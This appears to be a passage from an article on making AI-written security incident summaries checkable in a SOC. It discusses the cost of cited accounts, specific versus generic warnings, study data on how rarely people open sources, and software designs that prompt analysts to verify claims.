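An analyst who disagrees with the inference can see which two records and which assumption to challenge. "Likely" is still a judgement, because nobody has measured how often an intruder uses the same hotel as the victim. A SOC that keeps such accounts can later count how many of its "likely" claims were true.

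### What the extra detail costs

The account is more than three times as long as the original narrative. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 35 seconds more to read it, or nearly an hour more over 100 accounts. CAMS also costs about eight times as much to run as a single request to a model, and it takes 65 seconds of computing time per summary. Guan calculates that the time saved makes up for the delay once a reader checks three claims. If nobody checks any, the SOC gains little from the citations. It makes sense to use the full format when the account could lead someone to lock a user account, isolate a machine or dismiss a serious alert, and to give only the opening lines and the gap otherwise.

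Analysts may also ignore the warnings. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment followed answers that visibly contradicted themselves, and the analysts in the university SOC deleted the assistant's caveats from 26 reports, sometimes with good reason. A general notice that AI can make mistakes appears on every account, so it can't help analysts decide which to doubt. A specific warning, such as "The file server's logs had stopped arriving", applies to one case and shows the analyst where to look. The software should mention a gap only if the missing information could change the analyst's decision, or analysts will learn to skip these warnings too.

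The hardest problem to avoid when showing sources is that people may not open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question. People chose whether to open the sources, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Analysts have more at stake than paid volunteers and know their logs better, but they also have other alerts waiting.

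A SOC can print the relevant line of each record beside the claim it supports, so that analysts need to open sources less often. Before an analyst locks an account, the software could require them to open the records behind the one or two claims that justify doing so. It could also log which records analysts open, so that the SOC can check whether they use the citations before it relies on citations as a safeguard.
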